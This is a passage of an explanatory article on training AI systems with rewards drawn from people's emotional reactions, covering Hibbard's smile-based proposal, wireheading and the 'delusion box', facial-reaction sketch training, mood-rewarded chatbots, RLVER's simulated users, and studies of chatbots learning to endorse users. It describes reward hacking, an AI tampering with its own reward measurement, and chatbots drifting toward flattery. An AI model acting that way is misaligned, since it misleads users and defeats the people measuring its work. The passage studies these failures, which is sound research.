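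The speech work supports part of each argument. Han and colleagues' generator had much less to gain from long pauses once their reward model had learned from the generator's own clips, so continued learning helps. But they could retrain the reward model only because its early mistakes were harmless and somebody could still change the reward, and neither condition holds once Yudkowsky's scenario begins.

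His other objection, in *Magical Categories*, applies even if the recogniser labels every human expression exactly as Hibbard would. A powerful enough machine could still earn its reward by forcing people's faces into permanent smiles. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted a similar objection. He wrote that the true error in his idea was that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Having identified that error, he considered the smiley argument moot.

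A machine might also tamper with the measurement instead of influencing people. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) recounts Ring and Orseau's result that reinforcement learners with access to a "delusion box", which lets them alter the reward they observe, choose to use it. The equivalent for a machine that watches faces would be to hold a photograph of a smile in front of its own camera.

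A mild form of the problem doesn't require a superintelligence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people look 0.5 happy after frank advice and are better off a month later, while flattery makes them look 0.8 happy but leaves them no better off. A perfect recogniser would score these reactions 0.5 and 0.8, so training would favour flattery.

### Sketches that make people smile

The first experiments of this kind used real faces. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) reports that Gordon and colleagues used children's facial expressions in 2016 to reward a tutoring system, so that the children would stay engaged. Jaques and colleagues, at MIT and Google, believed they were the first to improve a generative model with people's involuntary reactions. They shared Hibbard's hope that a system motivated by people's satisfaction would be less likely to act against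 people's interests. They also imagined a home assistant that would learn from an angry tone of voice not to repeat what it had just done.

The generator was Sketch RNN, which turns a list of 128 numbers into a sketch of a cat, a crab or another object. A web application showed 334 sketches to 28 people and filmed their faces. A recogniser measured the intensity of expressions such as amusement and sadness, relative to each person's average. One network then learned to predict these reactions from the 128 numbers, and a second learned to adjust the numbers to improve the predicted reaction. The predictor does the same job as a reward model, although this is not reinforcement learning.

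In a pilot study with seven people, those who rated a sketch highly tended to look amused (a correlation of 0.55) and contented (0.58), while those who disliked one tended to look as if they were concentrating. But the signal was full of errors. People smiled at the idea of a computer making drawings and at their own faces on the screen, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. People also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen.

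Most of these errors were harmless here because the generator couldn't influence them. A person who smiles at the webcam smiles at good and bad sketches alike, so changing the drawing doesn't increase the reward from that smile. But the generator does appear to have learned to give cats larger, smiling faces with whiskers. This may be better drawing, or a shortcut to reward if people tend to smile back at a smiling cat.

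A separate test suggests that the sketches really improved. Seventy-nine people compared sketches from the two versions without knowing which model had drawn which. They preferred the trained version's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or 62% to 38%. In another test with 76 people, the trained version's sketches also prompted more amusement and less sadness, though both differences only just reached statistical significance. The preference test is the stronger evidence because the training signal didn't include stated preferences. The optimisation was light, with fewer than 70 sketches of each object to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show what stronger optimisation would have done to the sketches.

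### Chatbots rewarded for the user's mood

A year later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to chatbots. The researchers collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 early chatbots, then trained new ones on this fixed record. The reward combined positive sentiment in the user's text, the number of words they typed, how long they stayed, and their laughter, counted as the number of times "ha" appeared. The chatbot could also earn points for asking questions, regardless of how the user responded.

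Without a KL penalty, the chatbot gamed the reward for asking questions by asking one in every turn and filling every reply to the 30-token limit, often with nonsense such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, its language stayed plausible and became cheerful, polite and supportive. The researchers think it adopted this tone because people in the recorded conversations had responded well to it.

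They also trained a separate chatbot on each reward alone, always with the KL penalty. People rated the results for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, so the total can range from 5 to 35.

| Reward | Total rating |
|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 ± 1.63 |
| Words the user typed | 13.70 ± 1.44 |
| Users' manual votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 |
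| User's laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 |
| Similarity to the user's message | 12.43 ± 1.75 |

Sentiment ranked first, which Jaques and colleagues took as a sign that emotional signals matter, but its lead over questions was well within the margins of error. Manual votes did badly partly because people rarely cast them.

The trained chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than the untrained one, as they were rewarded for doing, but people did not rate them as better. The researchers say this is because their rewards don't cover everything that makes a good conversation. All the chatbots were poor by current standards, so the useful result is this pattern rather than the scores.

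### A simulated user's feelings

Real people react too slowly for large-scale training, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, replaced them with a language model. In their system, from Tencent, DeepSeek-V3 plays a user with a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply from the chatbot it reasons about how the user would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the user's next message. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward is the last score divided by 100:

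$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

If the user starts miserable, warms to the chatbot and ends at 85, the whole conversation earns 0.85.

Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in the score through explicit reasoning about its character. The word usually describes rewards that anyone can check, such as a reward for correctly answering a mathematics problem. A reader can follow the simulator's reasoning, but there is no correct answer to check the score against, and the score is still a language model's judgement.

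Training raised a chatbot with 7 billion parameters from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that led the ranking at the time, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. But DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and the test, so the chatbot was tested with the same judge it had trained with. In everyday chat, scored with the same kind of simulator, the trained chatbot scored 62.1 and Gemini 83.3, so some of the chatbot's skill seems specific to the conversations it trained on.

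The researchers checked whether the chatbot was gaming the reward with longer replies, and found that length didn't explain the scores. They also classified what the chatbot was doing. Praise and what they call deep empathy became much more common during training, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. They interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But the same figures would appear if the simulated user just liked praise, and DeepSeek-V3 again did the classifying. Versions trained without a written reasoning step tended towards stock phrases such as "You're not alone", yet the one trained with PPO still scored 61.7. To tell empathy from flattery, the researchers would need to ask real people whether talking to the chatbot had helped them.

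Making the simulated user stricter didn't solve this. Wang and colleagues built a version that was more reserved and accepted fewer of the chatbot's approaches. The chatbot trained on it scored 44.7 with strict users, compared with 59.6 for the one trained on ordinary users. They suggest that a user who is hard to please gives a chatbot early in training too little feedback to learn from.

### When some users want agreement

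RLVER's main protection against gaming is variety, since a trick that pleases one kind of user may fail with another. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) shows a weakness in this defence. It used RLVER's user profiles but varied how many users sought validation. When more did, the chatbot learned to endorse what users said, including those who wanted to reflect on their problem or analyse it. In training conversations, endorsement of that group rose from 0.71 to 0.92. In the comparison runs, no checkpoint moved by more than 0.03 in the test.

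The explanation is that the chatbot can't tell which kind of user it has. A user's first message identified the goal with a balanced accuracy of only 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Suppose, with made-up rewards, that half the users want validation and half want reflection:

| Reply | User wants validation | User wants reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Challenge | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Challenging is better for a user who wants reflection. But if the chatbot's predictions that a user wants reflection are right 63% of the time, endorsing gets an average reward of 0.71 and challenging gets 0.59, so the best policy is to endorse everybody. The chatbot also rarely challenged users during training, so GRPO had few chances to reinforce it.

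Replacing the emotion score made little difference. The researchers instead used ratings from another language model, which read the whole conversation without seeing the user's profile or emotion score and had no instructions about agreement. According to one judge, endorsement still rose by 0.184, compared with 0.208 under the emotion reward. The new ratings correlated with the emotion score at 0.76, probably because the rater could read the user's pleased replies. A reward that isn't designed to measure emotion can therefore pick up the audience's emotions indirectly.

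Other researchers have tried to make the reward itself more discriminating. *Echo-N1* (2025) combines a reward for empathy with one for human-like conversation, partly to prevent gaming. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward whose criteria change from turn to turn, so it can favour comfort at one point and guidance at another. Adding it to RLVER improved scores on three benchmarks, according to three different language models. Its developers warn that it could also make a chatbot more persuasive, and want deployed systems monitored for manipulation and over-reliance.

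*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes to penalise a chatbot for mirroring the user's mood:

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} - \lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(E(x),E(y)) - \tau\right).$$

Here $E$ is a sentiment model that turns the user's message $x$ and the reply $y$ into embeddings, and "sim" is their cosine similarity. The suggested values, λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, are theoretical starting points, not experimental results. With these values, a reply with a similarity of 0.9 loses 0.06 points. The penalty measures tone instead of agreement. If an angry user describes a quarrel, a calm reply saying the user was completely right could escape the penalty, while a cheerful reply to good news would be penalised.
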